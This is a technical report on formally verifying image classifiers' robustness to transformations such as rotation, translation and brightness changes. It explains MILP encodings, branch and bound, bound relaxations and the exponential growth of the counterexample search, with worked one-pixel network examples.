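# Formal verification of neural networks' robustness to input transformations, and the complexity of counterexample search

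## What it means for a network to be robust to transformations

Formally verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that it behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Testing can only establish this for the inputs that were tried. Much of the work on verification concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. A natural requirement is that the label should stay the same when a change leaves the content of the picture alone. For example, a stop sign should still be labeled a stop sign when the camera tilts by three degrees or a cloud covers the sun.

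A network is transformationally robust at a given image if its decision stays the same under every transformation in a stated set, such as all rotations up to five degrees. A transformation that changes the decision is a counterexample. A verifier is a program that tries to prove robustness by ruling out counterexamples everywhere in the set. This search can exceed the available time or memory, in which case the verifier stops without an answer.

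### Scores and margins

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour one. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a dataset used throughout this field, is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The network passes the list through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a sum s. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the neuron then outputs max(0, s), which is s when s is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function.

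The last layer has one neuron for each class and skips the ReLU step. Each neuron's sum is the score for its class, and the network chooses the class with the highest score. The margin over a rival class is the chosen class's score minus the rival's. If a picture of a 3 scores 7.1 for "3" and 5.9 for "5", the margin of the correct class over "5" is 1.2. The decision holds until a transformation pushes that margin, or the margin over another digit, below zero.

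*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) calls the margin over the strongest rival the class confidence. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness using the smallest margin over each rival class that any permitted image can produce. If all of these minima are positive, the network is robust on that set of images.

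### Transformations and their parameters

Here, a transformation is a function that takes an image and a few numbers, called the transformation parameters, and returns another image. A translation has two parameters, the horizontal and vertical shifts. Scaling has one, the factor by which the image grows or shrinks, and rotation has one, the angle. Changes of brightness and contrast have two parameters, μ and ν, and replace each pixel's value p with μp + ν without moving the pixel. A factor μ between 0 and 1 lowers the contrast, a factor above 1 raises it, and a positive ν brightens the image. With μ = 1.1 and ν = 0.05, a pixel of value 0.5 becomes 0.6. Transformations can also be combined, so a rotation followed by a translation has three parameters.

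Rotation is much harder to handle than changes in brightness and contrast, where a pixel's new value depends linearly on μ and ν. A rotated pixel seldom lands exactly on another pixel, so the software works backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, it finds the corresponding point in the old picture and mixes the values of the four pixels around that point (bilinear interpolation). As the angle changes, the pixel's value follows a curve with kinks, and verifiers need extra machinery to enclose that curve between bounds. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) follow one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign while the camera turns through ten degrees, and its value goes from black to white and then to grey.

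The parameter domain is the set of parameter values that the proof should cover, usually a range for each parameter. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), for instance, allows angles between −γ and γ, scaling factors between 1 − λ and 1 + λ, and shifts up to a set number of pixels in each direction. Whoever sets these limits has to judge how far an image can be transformed before its label should change. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so if the domain included that rotation, a robust network would have to misclassify the rotated image.

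### The definition

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, gave the property the form that this field still uses. Write N for the network's decision, T for the transformation, D for its parameter domain and T[d] for the transformation with its parameters set to the values d. The network is locally transformationally robust at an image x if

N(T[d](x)) = N(x) for every d in D.

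A counterexample is a d in D for which the two sides differ.

The right-hand side contains the network's own decision, not the true label, so a network that mistakes a certain 7 for a 1 at every angle in the domain satisfies the definition. For this reason, experimenters tend to start from images that the network classifies correctly, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio did with the 100 digits in their tests. Their verifier handled translation, scaling, brightness and contrast, but not rotation, which the definition also covers.

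A patent application, *Verifying Neural Networks* (2024), defines the property more loosely, requiring the output to stay within a given tolerance under every transformation in a class. This definition also covers networks that output a number or a control signal, and inputs such as sound recordings. For a classifier, the output is within tolerance if the predicted class stays the same.

Local robustness is a property of a network at one image. A proof that a network keeps its decision for one photograph of a stop sign, at every angle up to five degrees, does not cover the next photograph, even one taken by the same camera a second later. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that adding more images does not solve this, because robustness at any number of images implies nothing about an image outside the collection, and the space of possible images is far too large to cover piece by piece.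 If a verifier proves a network robust at 80 of 100 test images, the proofs apply only to those 80, and any claim about images outside the test set is a statistical inference from a sample.

No useful classifier can be robust at every image. A network that can return two different labels has a boundary between them, and a slight change of brightness changes the label of an image close enough to that boundary. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore require robustness only at images where the class confidence exceeds some threshold, and they compute the lowest threshold at which this holds. This is much harder than checking a single image. Most verifiers still check one image at a time, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes, although network designers would like to know about all the relevant images.

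### How this differs from robustness in a norm ball

Most verification research has dealt with a property other than robustness to transformations. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual form of this property, which requires the network to return the same class for every image within a distance ε of the original. These images form a norm ball. Under the L∞ norm, the most common measure of distance, each pixel may change independently by up to ε.

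The ball also fits the general definition. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen write it as a transformation with one parameter per pixel, so an MNIST digit has 784. A change of brightness has a single parameter, which shifts all 784 pixels by the same amount. If the offset ν runs from −0.1 to 0.1, the brightened and darkened images form a line segment in the space of images. The smallest L∞ ball that contains them is a 784-dimensional cube with that segment as its diagonal, so almost none of the images in the cube can be produced by changing the brightness.

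The mismatch is worse for geometric transformations. Shifting a white stroke on a black background by one pixel flips the pixels along its edges between black and white, the largest change a pixel can undergo. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a ball around the original image needs a radius close to 1 to contain the shifted image, and a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. Even a radius of 0.5 is too large. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within that distance of every image, so a network that was robust at this radius around both an image of a 3 and an image of a 5 would have to classify the grey image as both.

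Kouvaros and Lomuscio illustrate the point with one MNIST digit. A brightened copy lies at a distance of 17.16 from the original, which they describe as an L∞ distance, and a copy with random noise lies at 16.02. Any ball around the original that includes the brightened copy therefore includes the noisy one. A person would certainly give the brightened copy the original label but might hesitate over the noisy one. A verifier that checks the whole ball would have to report a failure if the network gave the noisy copy a different label, even if the network handled changes in brightness well.

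This is a single pair of pictures, and the judgement about what a person would say is the researchers' own. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence, from human labellers. The researchers altered MNIST digits within an L∞ ball of radius 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the full pixel range, and tried to make each one look like a different digit. The labellers chose a new label for 37% of the images produced by an automatic procedure and 88% of those made by hand. The researchers then tested a network that had been proved robust at this radius for 87% of the test digits. On the handmade images, it agreed with the labellers only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even where people had changed theirs. These images were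 designed to change people's labels, and they came from the simplest data set in common use, so the percentages do not carry over to ordinary pictures. They do show that balls of this size contain images whose label ought to change.

A proof over a large ball would be valid for any transformation whose images all lie inside it, but such a proof rarely exists. Durand and colleagues note that the ball discards the constraints that define the transformation, and that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove robustness. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that methods built for norm balls could not certify rotation or scaling for this reason. Geometric verifiers have since worked from the transformation's parameters.

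### Why sampling is not a proof

When a transformation has only one to three parameters, trying many values is sometimes enough to determine whether a network is robust to it. For example, if a digit may move by up to three whole pixels in each direction, there are 7 × 7 = 49 possible pictures, and running the network on all 49 proves or refutes robustness. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) extended this idea by sorting the parameter values into groups that are equivalent for the check and trying one value from each.

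A continuously varying angle cannot be checked one value at a time. There are infinitely many angles between 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, and the margin can be positive at both ends but negative somewhere in between. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested each image on a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and translation. Some of the experiments used a finer grid of 7,500 instead, and the measured accuracy was slightly lower, so the coarser grid had missed some failures. The small difference suggests that the coarser grid is adequate for an estimate, but a proof must also cover the transformations that fall between the points of even the finer grid.

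Samples can contribute to a proof if one also knows how fast the margin can change. Suppose the margin is at least 1.2 at sampled angles spaced 0.1 degrees apart, and provably cannot change by more than 20 per degree. No angle in the range is more than 0.05 degrees from a sample, so the margin can fall by at most 1.0 between samples and stays positive throughout. A tight limit on the rate of change is hard to prove for a deep network. The provable limit is often far larger than the true rate, and then the samples have to lie very close together.

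### Proved, refuted, inconclusive

A verifier proves the property, refutes it by producing a counterexample, or reaches no conclusion. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) writes these results as 1, −1 and 0. Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the claimed counterexample and looking at the output. The organisers of the annual competition for verifiers do this, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. When tools disagree about a property, the burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation. A claimed proof has no equally simple check, so trust in it depends on the method.

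A verifier's proofs can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a property proved when a counterexample exists. Published soundness guarantees normally apply to the network as a function on exact real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these guarantees can fail in the rounded arithmetic of the computer that runs the network.

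In this report, a verifier is complete if it always arrives at a proof or a counterexample given enough time and memory. Usage varies, and Szász and colleagues instead call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. They point out that this definition includes a program that searches for counterexamples by guessing and declares the network robust whenever it finds none. Such a program is not sound, so its declarations of robustness are not proofs. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but not complete.

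Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a lower bound on the margin instead of its exact minimum. If the true minimum is 0.4, a lower bound of 0.1 proves that the network is robust. A lower bound of −0.3 leaves the property what Batten and colleagues call undecided, even though the network is just as robust. Tightening the bound or dividing the domain into smaller parts may then produce a proof.

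Complete verifiers also end inconclusively, but because they run out of time or computing resources. Kouvaros and Lomuscio claim that their method will find any misclassification that exists, "up to computational power". *Verifying Neural Networks* reports that on the large networks now common in computer vision, the process often runs out of computing resources before it produces a result. The competition sets a time limit for every task, and a complete verifier that hits the limit earns zero points, as does a program that crashes.

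## Why proving robustness becomes a search for a counterexample

Transformational robustness requires N(T[d](x)) = N(x) for every d in D, so it fails exactly when some d in D gives N(T[d](x)) ≠ N(x). Proving robustness therefore means proving that no such d exists. This step is purely logical and works for any property that begins with "for every". *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a formal language for stating what a network should do, in which "for all" abbreviates "there is no exception".

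The rewording helps because equations and inequalities can describe a counterexample. It consists of a value of d, the pixel values and neuron outputs that follow from it, and a set of scores in which some other class equals or beats the original one. A verifier can write these requirements as a system of constraints and search for values that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a counterexample, and a proof that no solution exists is a proof of robustness.

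In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that every method they compared searches for a counterexample. The annual competition for verifiers works the same way. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), each task comes with a file that defines a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the definition. For a robustness task, the file defines a counterexample as an input that the network assigns to any of the other classes.

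### Checking a counterexample and checking a proof

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network and needs only the parameter values from the verifier. In the 2025 competition, some tools omitted the network's output from their counterexample files or reported a different output from the one the organisers computed. Kaulen and colleagues discarded all the reported outputs and judged each counterexample by running the network on its input.

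A proof covers every d in the domain, so no single run can confirm it. An outsider would need a record of the reasoning. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a record for verifiers that divide a problem into cases. The record is a tree in which each branching point divides the problem into cases and each end point carries a short proof that its case contains no counterexample. A separate program checks that every division is correct and that every end point is free of counterexamples.

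The proof tree replicates the verifier's search, so a long search produces a large proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on the Marabou verifier, states that the number of divisions could be exponential in the number of neurons. Storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

Counterexamples are quick to check, so it makes sense to try guessing one first. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University that took part in the 2025 competition, starts by running the network on a fixed number of sample inputs. If one of them is a counterexample, NNV stops. Otherwise, it moves on to slower methods that can produce a proof.

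### Writing the transformation as constraints

Kouvaros and Lomuscio built a verifier called Venus on this reduction in 2018. They treat the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, which gives a composite network that takes the transformation parameters as inputs and outputs the class scores. The original image x is fixed, so its pixel values are constants in the system.

Venus describes each layer by the constraints of a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a system of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, here always 0 or 1. A linear constraint can multiply variables by constants and add the results, but cannot multiply variables together. Venus passes the system to Gurobi, a general-purpose MILP solver.

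Brightness and contrast changes fit this form directly. The system has one variable for the contrast factor μ and one for the brightness offset ν, each confined to its range in the domain. For each pixel of value p, an equation sets the new value to μp + ν. An MNIST digit gives 784 equations, which all share μ and ν, and none needs a whole-number variable.

Translation is more awkward, because a pixel's new value depends on whatever lay next to it in the image, and no linear formula in the size of the shift can express that. Kouvaros and Lomuscio allow only shifts by whole pixels and give each possible shift its own binary variable, which equals 1 if that shift applies and 0 otherwise. A further constraint makes these variables add up to 1, so that exactly one shift applies. Take a row of three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and allow the middle position to take its value from the left,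 from itself or from the right. With binary variables a, b and c for the three shifts, the new middle value is

0.2a + 0.9b + 0.4c, where a + b + c = 1.

Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction need 49 such variables. Scaling likewise uses one binary variable for each whole-number factor. To shrink an image by a factor of 2, the formula replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average, and to enlarge it, the formula repeats each pixel over a 2 × 2 block.

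These formulas are linear only because the pixels of x are constants. A second transformation would act on pixels that are variables, so the same formulas would multiply two variables. Extra variables and constraints can sometimes restore linearity, for instance when a contrast change follows a translation. Kouvaros and Lomuscio state that their result holds for any finite sequence of their transformations, but the formulas they print would need such additions to handle a sequence.

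A camera can move by a fraction of a pixel, and modelling such a shift requires interpolation between neighbouring pixels. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried to write interpolation as an MILP and found that it took an overwhelming number of binary variables. They replaced it with a perturbation layer between the transformation and the network, which lets every pixel change independently by up to a fixed amount ρ. This layer needs two inequalities per pixel and no binary variables. They hoped that the images produced by fractional shifts would all lie within ρ of some image produced by a whole-pixel shift.

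### Writing the network as constraints

The weighted sum s that each neuron computes is already linear. So is a convolution, the operation in image networks that applies one small set of weights at every position in the picture. The difficulty lies in the ReLU step, y = max(0, s). Bollig writes it as a choice between two cases: either s ≤ 0 and y = 0, or s > 0 and y = s. An MILP has no "or", so Kouvaros and Lomuscio express the choice with a binary variable δ and a large constant M:

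- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ s
- y ≤ s + Mδ
- y ≤ M(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ s. Together with the second line, this gives y = s. By the first line, s must then be at least 0, so the neuron is on. If δ = 1, the fourth line becomes y ≤ 0, so y must equal 0 and s cannot be positive, which means the neuron is off. In each case one line still contains M, but it has no effect if M is large enough.

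If M is too small, the verifier can produce a false proof. Suppose M = 1 and some input gives a neuron the sum 4. With δ = 0 the constraints require both y = 4 and y ≤ 1, and with δ = 1 they require both y = 0 and y ≥ 4. Neither is possible, so the constraints exclude that input. If it was the only counterexample, the solver will find no solution and the verifier will report that the network is robust.

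Bunel and colleagues use an encoding by Tjeng and Tedrake that replaces M with a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. In their worked example a neuron adds two inputs that each lie between −2 and 2, so its sum lies between −4 and 4, and these two numbers take the place of M. For deeper layers they pass the ranges forward through the network one layer at a time. (In their version δ = 1 means that the neuron is on.)

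Many image networks also contain max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a small block of neighbouring values. For a block of four values x1 to x4 with maximum y, Kouvaros and Lomuscio use two binary variables:

- y ≥ x1, y ≥ x2, y ≥ x3 and y ≥ x4
- y ≤ x1 + M(δ1 + δ2)
- y ≤ x2 + M(1 − δ1 + δ2)
- y ≤ x3 + M(δ1 + 1 − δ2)
- y ≤ x4 + M(2 − δ1 − δ2)

When both binary variables are 0, the second line becomes y ≤ x1, so y equals x1 and x1 must be the largest of the four. Each of the other three settings likewise makes y equal to a different value. Earlier encodings used one binary variable per value, so this one needs half as many for a block of four, and the reduction is greater for larger blocks.

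The last group of constraints describes the change of decision by requiring some rival class to score at least as high as the original class. Binary variables identify that rival by a binary number. The ten MNIST digits need four of these variables. Four variables can represent sixteen numbers, so extra constraints exclude the original class and the six numbers that don't correspond to a digit.

The finished system has no quantity to maximise or minimise, so the solver only has to find a solution or prove that none exists. Bunel and colleagues instead add a final layer that computes the smallest margin, then minimise that margin over the whole domain. A positive minimum proves the property and shows by how much it holds, while a negative one comes with a counterexample. The solver need not compute the minimum exactly, because its sign is enough to determine whether the property holds.

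*Verifying Neural Networks* observes that, apart from the variables for shifts and scales, the number of binary variables typically grows in proportion to the number of neurons. These binary variables make the problem hard. Bunel and colleagues point out that the problem would be an ordinary linear program without the ReLU constraints, which make it NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

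### A network with one pixel

A very small network illustrates the complete system. The image is one pixel of value 1, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the transformation adds an offset t between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons receive the new pixel value, 1 + t. One subtracts 1 from it and outputs h1 = ReLU(t). The other subtracts 1.2 and outputs h2 = ReLU(t − 0.2). Class A scores 0.3 + h1 and class B scores h2, so the margin of A over B is 0.3 + h1 − h2. At t = 0, both neurons output 0 and the network classifies the image as A.

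A counterexample has to satisfy all of these constraints:

- −1 ≤ t ≤ 1
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ t, h1 ≤ t + 1.2δ1 and h1 ≤ 1.2(1 − δ1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ t − 0.2, h2 ≤ t − 0.2 + 1.2δ2 and h2 ≤ 1.2(1 − δ2)
- 0.3 + h1 − h2 ≤ 0
- δ1 and δ2 are each 0 or 1

M = 1.2 is large enough here, because t stays between −1 and 1 and t − 0.2 stays between −1.2 and 0.8. The system has no solution, because t is always larger than t − 0.2, so h1 is never smaller than h2 and the margin never falls below 0.3. The network is therefore robust for every offset in the domain. A person can see this from the formula, but a general solver has to work through the possible settings of δ1 and δ2 to reach the same conclusion.

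Doubling the weight that class B gives to the second neuron changes the margin to 0.3 + h1 − 2h2. For offsets below 0.2, the second neuron is off and the margin is at least 0.3. From 0.2 upwards, both neurons are on and the margin is 0.3 + t − 2(t − 0.2) = 0.7 − t, so every t above 0.7 is a counterexample. A solver might return t = 0.8 with δ1 = δ2 = 0, which can be confirmed by running the network once. The pixel value is 1.8, the neurons output 0.8 and 0.6, and class B wins by 1.2 to 1.1.

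### Theorem 1 and its proof

By Kouvaros and Lomuscio's Theorem 1, a network is locally transformationally robust for a given transformation and image if and only if the MILP's constraints have no solution. The proof establishes each direction by its contrapositive.

Suppose the system has a solution. Its values for the transformation parameters make up some d in the domain. The constraints for each layer force every neuron to take the value it has when the network runs on T[d](x). The last group of constraints ensures that a rival class scores at least as high as the original class. Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the network's decision at d differs from its decision on x, so the network is not robust.

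Conversely, if the network is not robust, then some d in the domain changes the decision. Running the network on T[d](x) gives a value for every pixel and neuron. These values satisfy the constraints for all the layers, and because the decision has changed, some rival class scores at least as high as the original class. The values are therefore a solution of the system.

The second direction makes a proof of robustness trustworthy because it guarantees that every real counterexample appears among the system's solutions. If the system has no solutions, no counterexample exists. The published argument for the first direction, that every solution is a real counterexample, has two gaps.

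### Ties between classes

The constraints require a rival class to score at least as high as the original class, and the proof relies on this changing the decision. If the two scores are equal, the decision may not change. For example, if the domain of the second one-pixel network is restricted to offsets from −1 to 0.7, the only offset that satisfies the constraints is t = 0.7, where both classes score exactly 1.0. Whether the network is robust then depends on how it breaks ties. Bollig's lecture notes treat the highest-scoring classes as a set and assign the input to the one with the lowest number. Under that rule, if A has the lower number, the decision stays at A across the whole domain, even though the constraints have a solution.

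Replacing "at least as high" with "higher" would repair the logic, but an MILP cannot contain strict inequalities. Requiring the rival class to lead by some small amount, such as 0.001, would avoid them, but the verifier would then miss any counterexample with a smaller lead and would no longer be sound. Bunel and colleagues instead define a network as robust only if the original class scores strictly higher than every other, so a solution at a tie is a genuine counterexample. Exact ties are rare in a trained network with thousands of weights, and counting them as violations keeps the verifier sound, since it can only make the verifier withhold a proof.

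### The perturbation layer

The second gap matters more in practice. Theorem 1 is about the full system, including the perturbation layer, but the proof describes a composite network with only the transformation and the original layers. The proof is correct if ρ = 0. If ρ is larger, a solution consists of a d together with a separate change to each pixel, and the pixel changes alone may change the decision.

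The one-pixel network shows how this happens when its weight stays doubled, t ranges from −1 to 0.6, and ρ = 0.2. No offset in this domain is a counterexample, since the margin is still 0.1 at t = 0.6. But the perturbation layer can raise the pixel from 1.6 to 1.8, where the decision changes to B, so the system has a solution. Running the network on the pixel with only the 0.6 offset applied shows that this solution is a false alarm, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust, so the result is inconclusive. When ρ is above zero, the method that Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe as complete is complete only for a stronger property, which also requires the same decision on all the perturbed images.

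They present the extra images as an advantage. They argue that if ρ equals what they call the variance of the image, the layer contains every image that interpolation could produce, so a proof holds for any interpolation method. But ρ may need to be larger than that. Suppose a white area of value 1 meets a black area of value 0, and the image shifts sideways by half a pixel. Interpolation gives the pixels along the edge a value of 0.5, while a whole-pixel shift can only make them 0 or 1, so ρ must be at least 0.5. The statistical variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so if that is the variance they mean, it is too small for such an edge.

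Setting ρ to 0.5 allows far too many images. As with a norm ball of that radius, the uniformly grey picture is within 0.5 of every image, so proofs would be possible for at most one of the ten digits. A small ρ avoids this, but the proof then covers only whole-pixel shifts and slight noise, so the network might still fail when the image moves by a pixel and a half. Kouvaros and Lomuscio list the parameter domains of their experiments but not the ρ they used.

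### When trying every value is enough

Without the perturbation layer, whole-pixel translations can be checked without a MILP by running the network on every shifted image. There are 49 such images for shifts of up to three pixels along each axis. The number of runs does not depend on how many neurons the network has, whereas every neuron adds constraints and binary variables to the MILP.

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* counts the runs this approach needs for other transformations. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so there are only 511 possible brightness offsets and at most 65,536 contrast factors. The number of translations grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Rotation needs more runs. Covering the range from −2 to 2 degrees takes up to 95,496 angles for a 299 by 299 pixel image, and even this count relies on rounding each rotated pixel to the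 nearest position instead of interpolating.

These counts are finite because of the rounding. In the MILP of Kouvaros and Lomuscio, brightness and contrast vary continuously and pixel values are not rounded, so the constraints describe infinitely many images, and a verifier has to handle whole ranges of them at once. The perturbation layer also makes the set of translated images infinite. It surrounds each of the 49 shifted digits with a 784-dimensional cube, and a counterexample could lie anywhere inside any of these cubes.

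## How verifiers divide the search and how large it can grow

Branch and bound, which dates from 1960, starts with a lower bound on the margin over the whole parameter domain. If that bound is negative, the property is still undecided, so the method splits the problem into subproblems and bounds each one separately. Bounds tend to get tighter as the subproblems get smaller.

### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. It then repeats these steps:

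1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on its smallest margin.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, pick a promising parameter value, such as the one where the bound is lowest, and run the network on it. If the decision changes, stop and return this value as a counterexample.
4. If the decision stays the same, split the subproblem into cases that together cover all of it, and add them to the list.

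An empty list proves robustness, because any counterexample would lie in at least one case of every split, and the verifier discards a case only when the bound rules out a counterexample there. The cases can overlap without affecting the proof. For example, splitting a range into t ≤ 0 and t ≥ 0 puts t = 0 in both.

In this basic algorithm, the order in which the verifier takes subproblems from the list matters only when a counterexample exists, because a good order can help the verifier find it early. If the network is robust, the verifier has to discard every subproblem anyway. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) addresses how to choose the order.

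General-purpose MILP solvers use the same scheme, as the patent application *Verifying Neural Networks* explains. The solver first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program that it can solve quickly. This linear program is a relaxation, meaning that it keeps every real solution but may add false ones. If the relaxed problem has no solution, the network is robust. Otherwise the solver creates two subproblems, setting one binary variable to 0 in the first and to 1 in the second. By default, solvers commonly pick the variable whose relaxed value is closest to 0.5. This choice doesn't depend on what the variable represents, and verifiers built for neural networks try to choose better.

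### Bounding the margin

The one-pixel network shows how much the choice of relaxation matters. Its offset t lies between −1 and 1, and its two neurons output h1 = ReLU(t) and h2 = ReLU(t − 0.2). Its margin, 0.3 + h1 − h2, has a true minimum of 0.3.

The crudest method, interval arithmetic, records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Here h1 lies between 0 and 1 and h2 between 0 and 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.3 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.5. No single t gives −0.5, because h1 is 0 only when t ≤ 0 and h2 is 0.8 only when t = 1. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) attributes the looseness of interval bounds to ignoring how values depend on one another, and notes that the error grows with every layer.

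Linear bound propagation keeps more of the connection by bounding each neuron with formulas in the input. Suppose a neuron's sum s can be as low as l and as high as u. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable: it is either always on or always off, and its output is exactly s or exactly 0. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines:

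αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. The lower line may have any slope α from 0 to 1. The verifier works through the network one layer at a time, using the lines from earlier layers to find l and u for the next. It ends with a linear lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the domain, and the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate.

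In the example, the margin contains +h1 and −h2, so a lower bound needs the lower line for h1 and the upper line for h2. The sum of the second neuron ranges from −1.2 to 0.8, which gives the upper line 0.4(t + 1). Therefore

margin ≥ 0.3 + αt − 0.4(t + 1) = −0.1 + (α − 0.4)t.

If the lower line has slope α = 0, the lower bound is −0.5, reached at t = 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 1 the bound is −0.7, reached at t = −1. The patent application makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, so here α = 0.5 and the bound is −0.2. The best slope is α = 0.4, which gives a bound of −0.1.

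The triangle relaxation uses both lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1. It requires the neuron's output y to satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), which together enclose a triangle around the ReLU's graph. Minimising the margin now requires solving a linear program. For the one-pixel network the minimum is −0.1, at t = 0, where the relaxation allows h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.4. Running the network at t = 0 gives h2 = 0 and a margin of 0.3, so t = 0 is not a counterexample and the result is inconclusive.

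*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) derives the same triangle from an MILP that uses each neuron's own l and u. An encoding with one large constant M produces a weaker relaxation, and a needlessly large M leaves the solver with bounds that rule out almost nothing. With M = 1.2, letting δ1 and δ2 take fractional values lowers the bound for the one-pixel network to −0.2. With M = 100, which is equally valid as an exact encoding, the bound falls to −49.6.

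### The one-pixel network in two cases

Splitting on the first neuron resolves the example. If that neuron is off, t ≤ 0. The second neuron's sum is then at most −0.2, so it is off too, and the margin is exactly 0.3. The verifier discards this case.

If the first neuron is on, t ≥ 0 and h1 = t exactly. The second neuron's sum now ranges from −0.2 to 0.8, so the neuron is still unstable, but its upper line drops to 0.8t. The margin is at least 0.3 + t − 0.8t = 0.3 + 0.2t, which is never less than 0.3. The verifier discards this case too, and the proof is complete. An activation pattern specifies which neurons are on and which are off. Two neurons have four such patterns, but the verifier had to check only two cases.

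With the doubled weight, the margin is 0.3 + h1 − 2h2. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5 over the whole domain, reached at t = 0, where the network still classifies the input as A. Splitting on the first neuron again rules out counterexamples for t ≤ 0. For t ≥ 0, the bound is 0.3 + t − 1.6t = 0.3 − 0.6t, which is lowest at t = 1, where it equals −0.3. When the verifier runs the network at that point, class A scores 1.3 and class B scores 1.6, so the search ends with a counterexample even though the second neuron is still unstable for t ≥ 0.

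### Splitting on neurons: up to 2^N subproblems

Splitting on a ReLU neuron removes the relaxation error at that neuron. Once a subproblem fixes the state of every unstable neuron, the network is a single linear function within that subproblem. If the transformation is also linear in its parameters, as brightness and contrast are, a linear program finds the exact minimum margin. The verifier then either discards the subproblem or finds a real counterexample, so splitting on neurons yields a complete verifier.

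With N unstable neurons, full splitting produces 2^N subproblems. That is 1,024 subproblems for 10 neurons, about a million for 20, and about a billion for 30. For whole-pixel translations, exactly one of the 49 binary shift variables equals 1, so they multiply the count by 49 rather than 2^49.

On one of the hardest tasks that Zhou and colleagues report, which involves a network that controls a quadrotor, one version of their verifier worked through 2.6 billion subproblems in 58 hours, or about 12,500 per second. At that rate, 2^30 subproblems would take about a day and 2^50 about 2,800 years. The rate varies with the network and the hardware, but a machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more unstable neurons in the same time.

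N is usually smaller than the number of neurons in the network, since stable neurons need no splitting. It also depends on the parameter domain, because a wider domain gives each neuron more chance to switch. A network may have five unstable neurons when the brightness offset stays within 0.01 and several hundred when it can reach 0.2. According to the patent application, larger perturbations produce more unstable neurons.

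2^N is a worst case, which the verifier reaches only if it can discard almost no subproblems early. If the bound is positive after three splits, the verifier can discard every pattern that agrees with those three choices. With twenty unstable neurons, that removes 2^17, or 131,072, patterns at once.

### Splitting on parameters: m^k boxes

A verifier can also divide the parameter domain. Cutting each of k parameter ranges into m equal parts produces m^k boxes. With 100 parts per range, a rotation alone needs 100 boxes, while a rotation combined with horizontal and vertical translation has three parameters and needs a million, about as many as the possible activation patterns of twenty unstable neurons. In practice the verifier subdivides only the boxes it cannot yet discard, so the final boxes differ in size and there are often fewer of them.

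The number of boxes the domain must be split into depends on how loose the bound is compared with the margin. Suppose the bound on a box falls short of the true minimum by up to 5 for every degree of the box's width. If the smallest margin in the domain is 0.1, the boxes have to be narrower than 0.02 degrees, and a range of ten degrees takes about 500 of them. If the smallest margin is 0.01, it takes 5,000. Three such parameters, each split 5,000 ways, would take 125 billion boxes. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, splitting on parameters alone may never finish, but splitting on ReLU neurons always does.

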